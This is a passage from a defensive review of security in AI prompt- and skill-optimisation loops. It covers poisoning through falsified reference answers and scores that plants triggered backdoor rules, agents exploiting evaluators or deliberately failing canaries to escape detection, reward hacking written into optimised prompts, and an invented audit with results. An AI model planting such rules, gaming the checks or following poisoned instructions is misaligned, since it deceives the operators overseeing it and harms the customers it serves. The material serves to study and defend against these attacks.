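An operator would do better to check the canary's own result than to wait for a 100% score, because an agent that copies most of the stored answers but gets one ordinary case wrong would not trigger the alarm. The canary also has to stay out of the training cases. An honest agent always fails it, so the Critic would treat that failure as a mistake to fix, and the Optimizer might write a rule that makes the agent pass. A canary doesn't detect poisoning, because an agent can follow a planted rule about promotional codes without seeing the stored answers.

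### Thirteen interventions

Wahi reports 13 automatic rejections or reversions in about 50 rounds across the ten suites.

| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after PROCTOR applied the patch | 6 |
| The patch told the agent to use tools | 3 |
| The patch added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the scoring guide | 1 |
| The agent passed an impossible case | 1 |

Wahi is too generous in counting each of these as a corrupted or harmful promotion that the checks prevented. The two patches with too many examples came from a mismatch in PROCTOR's rules, because the models' shared instructions allowed three examples and the mechanical check allowed one. The last two rows match incidents from an early prototype and from runs without a sandbox, so the finished system may not deserve credit for them.

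All six patches that lowered the pass rate had already passed the mechanical checks and the Teacher's review. One of them cut a suite's score from 88.9% to 33.3%. Rerunning the tests caught these regressions, but it also used by far the most tokens. In the one run with full token counts, the tests used about 45 million tokens, compared with about 15,000 for the Critic, Optimizer and Teacher combined. None of the checks blocked a patch during that run.

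Wahi left the comparison with another optimiser to a companion paper, and nobody deliberately attacked the system. The 13 cases show that the checks sometimes trigger, but nobody knows how many bad patches got past them.

Wahi admits several other gaps. The Teacher is a language model judging text written to win its approval. During retries the Optimizer has access to the Teacher's earlier objections, so a patch that succeeds on the third attempt may be better or may only suit this Teacher better. The scan for tool instructions recognises only listed phrasings. A careful cheat could also escape detection by failing the canary on purpose.

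### A gate with a comparison run

*When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes the control that PROCTOR lacks, though neither study included an attacker. The agent solved command-line tasks and wrote skills from its experience over five rounds. One version stored every new skill. The other used a gate called Verifier-as-Gatekeeper, which checked each skill's format, replayed held-out tasks with and without the skill, and had a model look for invented facts, contradictions or unsafe advice. The gate then added skills to the active set one at a time, keeping each only if the set did better on held-out tasks.

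| Tasks solved | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every skill stored | 48% | 60% | 62% | 52% | 50% |
| With the gate | 52% | 58% | 62% | 68% | 72% |

By the end, the ungated agent had 179 skills and the gated one had 37. The final gap of 22 points is a little over two standard errors on 50 tasks, and the agents wrote their skills from those same tasks. On 200 simpler tasks from another benchmark, the gated skills scored 69.0% and the ungated ones 65.5%, a difference of seven tasks that could be chance.

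Removing the replay lowered the gated agent's final score by ten points, removing the joint selection by eight, removing the model's review by four, and removing the format check by two. With only 50 tasks, these differences are too small to rank the checks reliably, but they agree with Wahi's experience that measuring behaviour catches more than reading text. The replay used only 14 held-out tasks, so it could easily miss a skill that does slight or rare damage.

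Removing harmful skills after they had been stored worked poorly. When Shang and colleagues removed eight of them from the ungated agent's final collection, its score rose by only 1.7 points, although it had fallen by 12.3 from its peak. Also removing every later skill written under their influence recovered 6.7 points. They conclude that the damage is irreversible, but the evidence is weak. With three attempts at each task, 1.7 points is two or three successes out of 150, and part of the fall may have come from a lucky third round followed by more typical ones. Still, the result is another reason for an operator to check skills before storing them.

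### Vesper's check on high-scoring programs

Vesper, the search system that Ishibashi and colleagues built and compared with OpenEvolve, adds a step after scoring. A separate agent reads each program's code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. If the agent suspects an exploit, the program can't become a parent.

The checker flagged an average of 26 out of 338 programs written by GPT-5.2-codex, and an average of 92 out of 568 when agents could also consult a database of past attempts. It flagged none written by the cheaper GPT-5.1-codex-mini. Ishibashi and colleagues infer that more capable models cheat more. That is plausible, because the cheaper model also produced no absurd scores in runs without a checker.

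The researchers didn't compare the checker's verdicts with human judgements of which programs were honest, so its numbers of false alarms and missed exploits are unknown. The checker was GPT-5.1-codex-mini, which reviewed both its own code and code from GPT-5.2-codex, a stronger model.

The check also didn't improve the best valid score. Under a fixed budget, that score was lower with the checker in three of four comparisons and the same in the fourth, probably because checking used tokens that could have gone to generating more programs. For the runs without a checker, the researchers discarded any score above 3 when they reported results. That rule takes almost no computation and removes a score of ten billion, but it would miss an exploit that scored 2.64, just above the best valid result. An attacker might also write comments in a program to persuade the checker, as persuasive text can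 sway other judges.

### Testing a candidate one edit at a time

PROCTOR, like SkillOpt, accepts or rejects a candidate as a whole, which leaves it open to the carrier effect. Koh and colleagues propose leave-one-edit-out validation, which rescores the candidate with each edit removed in turn to see which edits the improvement depends on. They haven't tested it as a defence.

The refund shop's candidate has a money-back rule, an exchange rule and the planted rule that assigns gift-card complaints to OTHER. It gets 17 of 20 validation messages right, against 14 for the old prompt. The middle column below shows what happens when the shop removes one edit at a time.

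| Version | Score with correct reference answers | Score with two false reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| All three edits | 17 | 17 |
| Without the money-back rule | 15 | 15 |
| Without the exchange rule | 16 | 16 |
| Without the gift-card rule | 17 | 15 |

With correct answers, removing the gift-card rule changes nothing. The other two edits account for the whole gain of three messages, so the shop has a reason to question the removal.

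For the last column, two messages that every version gets right are replaced with two from customers who want their money back for a faulty gift card. The contractor has falsely labelled both as OTHER. The gift-card rule gives that label to both, so removing it lowers the score by two points, and the rule looks as valuable as the money-back rule. More messages labelled by the same contractor would only make this false result look more certain.

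The shop could repeat the test on messages that its own staff have labelled, where removing the gift-card rule would raise the score. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing independent metrics to detect replaced scores, and this could help in the same way if the attacker cannot influence one of the metrics. Neither check works if both sets of answers, or both metrics, depend on the same false source.

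#### Would the test work on real edits?

Koh and colleagues' experiment on the carrier effect included the right comparisons, although its purpose was to explain the attack. Removing the useful edit lowered the candidate's score a lot, while removing the hidden rule barely changed it. These scores are averages over ten scorings, and a single scoring would be noisier.

That comparison used a cleaned-up version of the hidden rule. In a separate test, the original wording raised the average from 0.2025 to 0.2250, a gain of less than one question, but the candidate passed the gate nine times in ten, up from five. A test that keeps any edit with a positive contribution might therefore keep a poisoned rule that also gives harmless style advice.

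Edits that contribute nothing are also common in uncompromised pipelines. *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* (2026) took edits that two optimisers had made to a navigation agent and added each one alone to the original version. The best edit from one optimiser gained 5.7 points and the best from the other gained 5.2, each close to the gain from that optimiser's full set of edits. The other edits changed the result by −3.6 to +0.3 points. The optimisers' records did not show which edits were useful.

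The test would flag many innocent edits, so deleting every flagged edit would be a mistake. A good rule that matters for one message in a hundred has a 37% chance ($0.99^{100}$) of affecting none of the messages in a validation set of 100, and a safety rule would seem useless in a test set without attacks. A person should review each flagged edit and can ask for a reason to keep it.

Testing each edit also takes time and money, since a candidate with four edits needs four more validation runs and validation is already the most expensive part of the loop. *SEPO* (2026) instead makes only one change per round and records which examples it fixed or broke, so the effects of one edit can't be confused with those of another. *Learning from Prompt itself* (2026) scores each part of a prompt by masking it and checking how the errors change. Both systems use this information to improve performance.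 A rule with a secret trigger would still have no measurable effect unless the trigger appeared in the test data.

### Recording where each edit came from

Per-edit testing measures how an edit changes the score, while provenance records show which tasks, users and answers the edit came from. If every example supporting the gift-card rule came from one contractor, the shop could see that before adopting the rule and could also find every other rule that depended on that contractor's labels.

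*EVISKILL* (2026) links each edit to a skill to the evidence for it, and replays and reassesses revised edits before accepting them. Its aim is to write better skills rather than to stop attackers. The pilot defence by Chen and colleagues uses provenance for security. It requires support from three users, rejects a pattern if one source supplies most of the evidence, and penalises records with very similar wording. Chen and colleagues also recommend keeping evidence against an update so that a maintainer sees both sides.

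They warn that authentic provenance isn't necessarily trustworthy, because a complete record can prove that the contractor supplied a label without showing whether the label is correct. The record also has to cover indirect influence. Shang and colleagues note that existing skill libraries don't store which older skills the model was reading when it wrote a new one. Without that information, nobody can reliably find the skills that were derived from a bad one.

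### Is a prompt easier to inspect than a model's weights?

Prompt optimisation is said to be a safer way to improve a model because everything it changes is written in the prompt. If a search favours cheating because it raises the score, the instruction to cheat should appear in the prompt, where a person can read and delete it.

Biddulph and Carroll ran GEPA in three settings where they had deliberately made the reward exploitable. In one, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint towards a wrong answer, and the reward was higher for following the hint. In another, the reward was higher for agreeing with a user's false beliefs, but only if the user trusted AI uncritically. In the third, the model had to criticise its own word puzzles, and admitting flaws could lower its mark.

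Optimised prompts that caused frequent cheating described the strategy in a clear majority of cases. Models retrained with reinforcement learning under the same rewards cheated at similar rates, but the reasoning they wrote before answering mentioned the strategy less consistently. When another model removed the instructions to cheat from the prompts, cheating became less common and true performance generally improved, while the flawed reward fell.

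This is good evidence that readable prompts help people find and repair this kind of fault, but the comparison with retrained models favours prompts. Biddulph and Carroll chose settings where a model can cheat without any written reasoning, so the retrained models had little need to mention it. The exploits also earned reward often during the search, which favoured prompts that stated them clearly, whereas an attacker who writes part of a prompt has good reason to be vague. Choosing prompts for their readability can also mean accepting less reward, since in two of the three settings no optimised prompt earned as much as reinforcement learning.

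Some prompts still caused cheating after the main instruction was gone. In the setting with trusting users, a leftover list of scientific-sounding jargon tended to make the model support the users' false beliefs. Similarly, the main text of one of Koh and colleagues' poisoned skills contained, besides the hidden rule, a milder instruction to obey any marker that prescribed an output. A reviewer could delete the hidden rule and leave the milder instruction in place, where it would help the next attacker.

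Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, show more directly that clear text can have unforeseen effects. They searched for fluent system prompts about tone, ritual or persona, and filtered out any that used words related to the task. With Qwen3.5-27B, these prompts averaged 73.2% over seven benchmarks, compared with 68.0% for PromptWizard, an optimiser that is allowed to describe the task. With three smaller models, the prompts did about as well as the better ordinary prompts.

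The same search found prompts that made models choose wrong answers, favour the first option or return even numbers, often more reliably than a direct instruction to do so. Some of these prompts had some connection to the behaviour, because the researchers asked for themes such as misdirection when they wanted wrong answers. The effects depended heavily on the model and benchmark, so an attacker would probably need access to a similar system to find such a prompt. But a reviewer who read one would see an odd style guide, with no instruction to answer incorrectly.

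Even a rule with an obvious meaning can mislead a reviewer. The poisoned skills in Koh and colleagues' experiment presented the attacker's rule as a verification procedure, with formatting advice. Wahi gives an example from contract review, where a limit on contract length might come from a professional standard or from an optimiser that derived it from failed test cases. The wording could be identical either way, so the reviewer would need the provenance record to tell them apart.

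## What should a security audit of such a pipeline cover?

Normal use rarely shows an operator whether acceptance checks and provenance records work. In a security audit, a tester runs harmless stand-ins for real attacks against an isolated copy of the pipeline and records how far each one gets.

No published study appears to have tested a full audit procedure for prompt optimisation. Some steps below repeat experiments or defences from the research. Steps marked *inference* follow only from how the loops and the attacks work.

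### Scope, inventory and write access

The auditor first needs to know how much the loop can change without a person's approval. Lin and colleagues call an agent self-evolving if a score or similar signal guides its changes, the changes last beyond one session, and nobody has to approve each one. Nearly every prompt optimisation loop has a guiding score and stores its results, so whether it fits the definition usually depends on the approval step. That step should not count if the reviewer approves every change within seconds (*inference*).

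Lin and colleagues also point out that defenders of an ordinary agent can rely on its weights and tools staying the same, but a self-evolving agent may be able to change its own checks. In a prompt pipeline, only the weights are sure to stay fixed. The scoring code, the gate and the judge's prompt should also stay fixed during a run, so the auditor should log in with the loop's account and try to edit each of them (*inference*).

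The inventory lists every text that can shape a later round: the live prompt, older versions, rejected candidates, stored examples, the optimiser's notes and the judge's prompt. It also lists every data source. For each entry, the auditor records who can write to it, including people without a login (*inference*). A permissions list that shows which three engineers can edit the judge's prompt won't show that any customer can influence the judge's critiques by sending a message the judge reads. The auditor needs to test each trust boundary, meaning each place where an outsider's material enters a component that treats it as the company's own.

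### One test for each entry point

The tests use a made-up marker, such as a nonexistent product code, and a harmless planted reply, so that a mistake does no damage. If the last column names researchers, the test adapts their experiment or a defence they proposed. The pass criteria are all inferences.

| Entry point | Test | Pass criterion | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task inputs | Put false scores inside 10% of messages, and run the loop with and without them | The finished prompts show no more of the planted behaviour with the false scores than without | Zhao and colleagues |
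| Training reference answers | Falsify the answers to messages that carry the marker, at several rates | No finished prompt produces the planted reply | Koh and colleagues |
| Validation reference answers | Falsify 5% to 10% of the validation answers in the same way | The pipeline rejects any candidate that wins only because of them | Koh and colleagues |
| Numeric scores | Change some scores on their way to the optimiser | A comparison with independent scores raises an alarm before adoption | Zhao and colleagues |
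| Written critiques | Put a request for an odd but harmless formatting rule in text that the judge reads | The rule appears in no candidate | Inference |
| Trajectories | Submit three records from one account that share a needless step | The step enters no skill without support from other users | Chen and colleagues |
| Prompts contributed by others | Submit a prompt with one needless rule | The merged prompt omits the rule, and accuracy stays within an agreed margin | Liao and colleagues |
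| Evaluation environment | Add an impossible case to the test suite, and store a fake answer file outside the sandbox | The agent fails the case and cannot open the file | Wahi for the case; inference for the file |
| Software | Offer the copy an altered package and an unsigned prompt | The copy accepts neither | Inference |

An audit should include trials that crash or time out in its total. Koh and colleagues count them and separately report how many trials finished. An auditor who drops them could report a clean result even if most trials never finished.

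The audit should also test whether the loop leaks customer data. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) describes a privacy audit in which auditors insert made-up, easily recognised records, called canaries, into training data and check whether the model's output contains them. These canaries are unrelated to the impossible test cases of the same name. In a prompt pipeline, the auditor can plant an invented name and phone number in a conversation, then search for them in every candidate and in the optimiser's notes (*inference*). Optimisers such as MIPRO can copy training examples into the prompt word for word, so data can leak even without an attacker.

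### What a count of passes can show

If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of seeing no successes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on $p$:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With no failures in 200 trials, the bound is about 1.5%. For a company that handles 10,000 conversations a week, that still allows up to 150 failures a week. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no failures.

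The trials also have to be independent. If the auditor uses 20 messages ten times each, and the model tends to treat a given message the same way every time, the 200 trials provide little more evidence than 20 independent ones, for which the bound is 14%.

The bound covers only inputs like the ones in the test. An auditor who tested Koh and colleagues' poisoned trivia skills on 200 ordinary questions would correctly conclude that the attacker's phrase appears in fewer than 1.5% of answers to such questions, but still miss the backdoor.

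All 200 trials also concern a single finished prompt. To estimate how often the loop lets a planted rule through, the auditor has to count complete runs of the loop, and the same formula then gives much weaker assurance. If an attack succeeds in none of three runs, the upper bound on its success rate is 63%, so even the spreadsheet attack that failed in all three of Koh and colleagues' runs might succeed more than half the time. The bound falls to 45% after five runs without a success and 14% after 20, and it takes 59 to get below 5%.

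Small risks also add up in a loop that runs every week. If an attacker keeps trying and each run independently has a 1% chance of adopting the rule, the chance that at least one of 52 runs adopts it is 41%.

### A worked audit of a weekly support prompt

In an invented example, the refund shop now has an agent that answers all its support messages, and every Sunday a pipeline improves the agent's prompt using the past week's conversations. A customer's star rating is for the old prompt's reply, so it can't score a candidate prompt's new reply to the same message. The shop instead uses the agent's reply in each five-star conversation as a reference answer, and a judge model scores how well the candidate's reply matches it. The pipeline draws 500 of these conversations, randomly splits them into 400 for training and 100 for validation, and publishes the winning prompt on Monday without review.

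The audit covers the support prompt, the judge's prompt, the pipeline's code and the last eight weeks of versions. It mainly checks whether an outsider can change what the agent writes to other customers.

#### What the inventory finds

The most serious problem is apparent before any test is run. Customers write the messages, and their ratings decide which replies become reference answers. Because the shop splits the conversations at random, customers also supply the validation answers. Anyone with an account therefore has much the same access as the dataset contributor in Koh and colleagues' stronger condition, although they must first get the agent to give the reply they want.

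Customers may also skew the optimisation without meaning to. People who get a refund they weren't entitled to will probably give five stars, so the agent could grant more of these refunds every week.

#### The runs

The auditors work on a copy of the pipeline that can't publish to the live system. They write down the main pass criterion before they start: the planted rule must not reach the final prompt in any run with 20 or fewer poisoned training conversations.

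They draw five random selections of 500 conversations and run the loop on each under six conditions, for 30 runs in total. Every poisoned run has a clean partner with the same data and split. Without partners, the scores are hard to interpret. Only one of Koh and colleagues' three poisoned trivia runs had a clean partner. The skills from the other two scored four and five questions lower than the skill from that run in the optimiser's own test, and nobody can tell whether the poison or a different selection of questions caused the difference.

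In four of the conditions, the poisoned conversations contain an invented promotional code, and their reference answer is a harmless fixed phrase. The shop and the results below are invented, but the results follow the general pattern of Koh and colleagues' experiments.

| Poisoned conversations | Runs in which a candidate contained the rule | Runs in which the final prompt contained it |
|---|---|---|
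| None | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 4 of 400 in training | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 20 of 400 in training | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 80 of 400 in training | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 20 of 400 in training and 10 of 100 in validation | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The pipeline fails the audit because the rule reached the final prompt in two runs with 20 poisoned conversations. The five runs with four poisoned conversations do not count as a pass either, since no successful attacks in five runs is compatible with an attack success rate of up to 45%.

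The auditors test each final prompt on 200 staff-written messages, with and without the code. The ten prompts that contain the rule produce the set phrase in reply to nearly every message with the code and to none without it. On ordinary messages, these prompts score within a point of the matching clean prompts, so the shop's weekly quality report would not have shown a problem.

In the sixth condition, the auditors alter 40 of the 400 training scores, giving full marks to replies that waive the receipt rule. They then test the final prompts on 200 refund requests without receipts. The agent waives the rule 19 times on average, compared with 8 times after the clean runs and twice with the original prompt. The altered run is worse than its partner in all five pairs, which would happen by chance once in 32 times. Nobody tampered with the scores in the clean runs, so the rise from two to eight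 there supports the worry about generous refunds.

Most companies that run such a loop could afford an audit of this size. Koh and colleagues' trivia runs used the same numbers of training, validation and test items, and each needed about 6,800 model calls and between 2.4 and 8.3 hours. At that rate, 30 runs would need about 200,000 calls and take three to ten days if run one after another, or less time in parallel. Support conversations with several turns would cost more.

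#### Repair and retest

The shop replaces the validation set with 100 tasks that its own staff write and label. That would not be enough by itself because of the carrier effect, so the shop also tests each edit separately and has a person approve every change.

The auditors repeat the test with 20 poisoned conversations, using 20 new random selections. They mix these runs with clean ones and don't tell the reviewer which are which, since a reviewer who expects an attack will read more carefully than usual (*inference*). In 15 of the 20 poisoned runs, a candidate contains the rule, but no final prompt does. The upper bound is now 14% and applies only to this rule, this amount of poison and this reviewer.

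#### The rollback drill

The auditors seed a copy of the pipeline with a rule from one customer account. They then tell the support team that the account has been malicious for the past six weeks and give the team an hour to restore a safe prompt in the copy.

The team restores the previous week's prompt within four minutes, but that prompt already contains the rule, which entered three weeks ago. Automatic rollback could make the same mistake. When repairs fail, Wahi's PROCTOR returns to the last known-good prompt, but "known-good" means only that the prompt passed the tests. The safe choice is the last version from before the malicious account's first conversation entered the loop (*inference*). The team needs five hours to find that version because the pipeline did not record which conversations led to which edits.

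The auditors then start the next Sunday's run on the restored copy, and the rule comes back. The recommendation to use it is still in the optimiser's notes. Some recent five-star conversations also contain the set phrase, because the agent used it while the poisoned prompt was live. To finish the rollback, the team has to delete the notes and exclude every conversation from those three weeks. A drill that stopped after restoring the old prompt would have missed both problems.

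### Why auditors should read rejected versions

In the invented audit, the final prompts in the row with four poisoned conversations were all clean, but one rejected candidate contained the rule. The same thing happened in the run by Koh and colleagues that ended before a carrier appeared. An auditor who read only the final skill would have missed that the loop would have adopted a backdoor if one candidate had happened to score higher.

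Candidates that fail the gate can still carry out the attack. Koh and colleagues tested one. It produced the attacker's output on 195 of 200 questions with the trigger, and on none after they deleted the rule.

In a weekly pipeline, each winning prompt is used to serve customers for a week, so a harmful prompt from March matters even if the April version is fine.

Reading every version is possible only if the pipeline keeps them. Koh and colleagues could trace each rule because they had saved the following for every step:

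- the optimiser's written analysis
- its proposed edits, the merged list and the edits that survived ranking
- the full text of each candidate, whether accepted or rejected
- the gate's decision and the scores behind it
- the final file and its results on held-out inputs

They also kept checksums, which show whether a file has changed since. An operator should also record the score for each validation item, the versions of all models and packages, and the account behind each conversation (*inference*). An investigator can later use the item scores to separate poisoned validation items from clean ones. These records contain customer data, so the operator also needs to restrict access and decide how long to keep them.

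### When to stop, roll back or audit again

The operator should agree on the criteria in advance, because a team that has just gained five points will be reluctant to give them up. All of the following are inferences.

| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| An agent passes an impossible case or opens a forbidden file | Stop the loop and discard the round's scores |
| A candidate contains a rule that nobody can explain or trace | Stop the loop and keep the incumbent |
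| The live prompt contains such a rule | Stop the loop and restore the last version from before the rule's earliest evidence |
| A data source turns out to be malicious or wrong | Remove every edit that depends on it, then rescore the incumbent |
| The live prompt doesn't match its approved signature | Restore the approved version and replace all credentials |

An audit result can go out of date. NIST warns that evaluations measure vulnerability at a particular moment, and that the result may change when new attacks appear, developers collect more data, or a model improves. Prompt pipelines are also sensitive to small changes in their settings. In SkillOpt, a single instruction had kept the optimiser from writing down the false spreadsheet rule.

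A full audit is due after any change to the target model, the optimiser, the judge, the gate or the edit budget, and whenever the loop gains a new data source or a new permission (*inference*). An incident or a newly published attack on a similar system is also a good reason for one. Between audits, a pipeline that runs weekly needs a smaller routine check, in which someone reads the differences between versions and reruns the impossible cases and the staff-written tests.

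### What official and professional guidance covers

Current guidance covers many of the ingredients of these attacks but says little about optimisation loops as such.

#### NIST

NIST's voluntary taxonomy lists four things an attacker on a generative AI system might control: training data, queries, outside resources such as web pages, and the model itself. Queries and outside resources apply directly to a prompt pipeline. Training data must also cover the conversations and reference answers used to optimise a prompt, and control of the model's parameters matters little when the weights stay fixed. The list omits attackers who control scores, although elsewhere the taxonomy names "data collection and scoring" among the dependencies in an AI supply chain.

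The taxonomy mostly treats a system prompt as something an attacker might override or steal. With prompt optimisation, an attacker might also help write it.

NIST also considers poisoning difficult in practice, because the attacker needs control over the training process. But its real-world examples all involve systems that kept learning from outsiders' input. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's Tay chatbot within a day in 2016, and spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter. A support prompt that is updated every week from customer input has the same weakness.

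#### OWASP and MITRE ATLAS

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, has separate lists for language model applications and for agents. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the 2026 list for language model applications, with prompt injection first, excessive agency third, supply chain risks fourth, and data and model poisoning fifth. Excessive agency applies to a loop that can publish its own prompts, and poisoning applies if an auditor extends it from models to prompts. None of the ten category names refers to optimisation or falsified scores. Lin and colleagues criticise the language model list, apparently in an earlier edition, for not covering how self-modification changes the risks it describes.

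OWASP's list of agent risks fits these pipelines more closely. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises its supply chain entry, ASI04, as covering compromised prompts as well as tools and plugins. This entry applies directly to a prompt or skill from an outside supplier, but it has to be extended to cover one that the operator's own optimisation loop has corrupted. For ASI06, memory and context poisoning, OWASP (2025) describes attacks that "reshaped behaviour long after the initial interaction". A skill that an agent learns from poisoned sessions has this effect, so of all the entries, ASI06 probably needs the least adaptation.

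MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. OWASP (2026) maps its language model risks to ATLAS, so auditors can report findings under identifiers that security teams already use. NIST cites an ATLAS incident that resembles the poisoning of a shared pool. Someone submitted many similar samples of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform, and VirusTotal then misclassified that family. The incident involved a malware classifier, so it applies to prompts only by analogy.

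#### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the only one of these texts with legal force, and its Article 15 applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. A prompt that helps decide who gets credit could therefore count as a high-risk use, but one that answers questions about shoe sizes normally would not.

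The European Commission's *Article 15* page contains two relevant duties. One requires systems that "continue to learn" after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains such feedback loops as cases where a model's outputs change the data it later receives. The shop's pipeline is a clear example because last week's replies become this week's reference answers. The article doesn't mention prompts, so it is less clear whether a system "continues to learn" when only its prompt changes. The article's purpose suggests that such a system should count, and a cautious company would assume so (*inference*).

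The other duty is to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. That wording is broad enough to cover a poisoned prompt. The article also lists specific measures against attacks on "the training data set" and on pre-trained components. An audit has to extend these measures to the data, scores and feedback of a loop that trains no weights. An employee or labelling contractor with permission to edit the data may not count as an unauthorised third party, so an audit limited to the legal wording could miss some of the most capable attackers.

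Article 15 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements, partly because technical standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Under the regulation, the Commission is also to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, and these could settle whether a changing prompt counts as learning.

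Most high-risk systems already on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The regulation doesn't specify whether weekly changes to a prompt count as a significant design change. A year of them might, though a single edited sentence probably would not.
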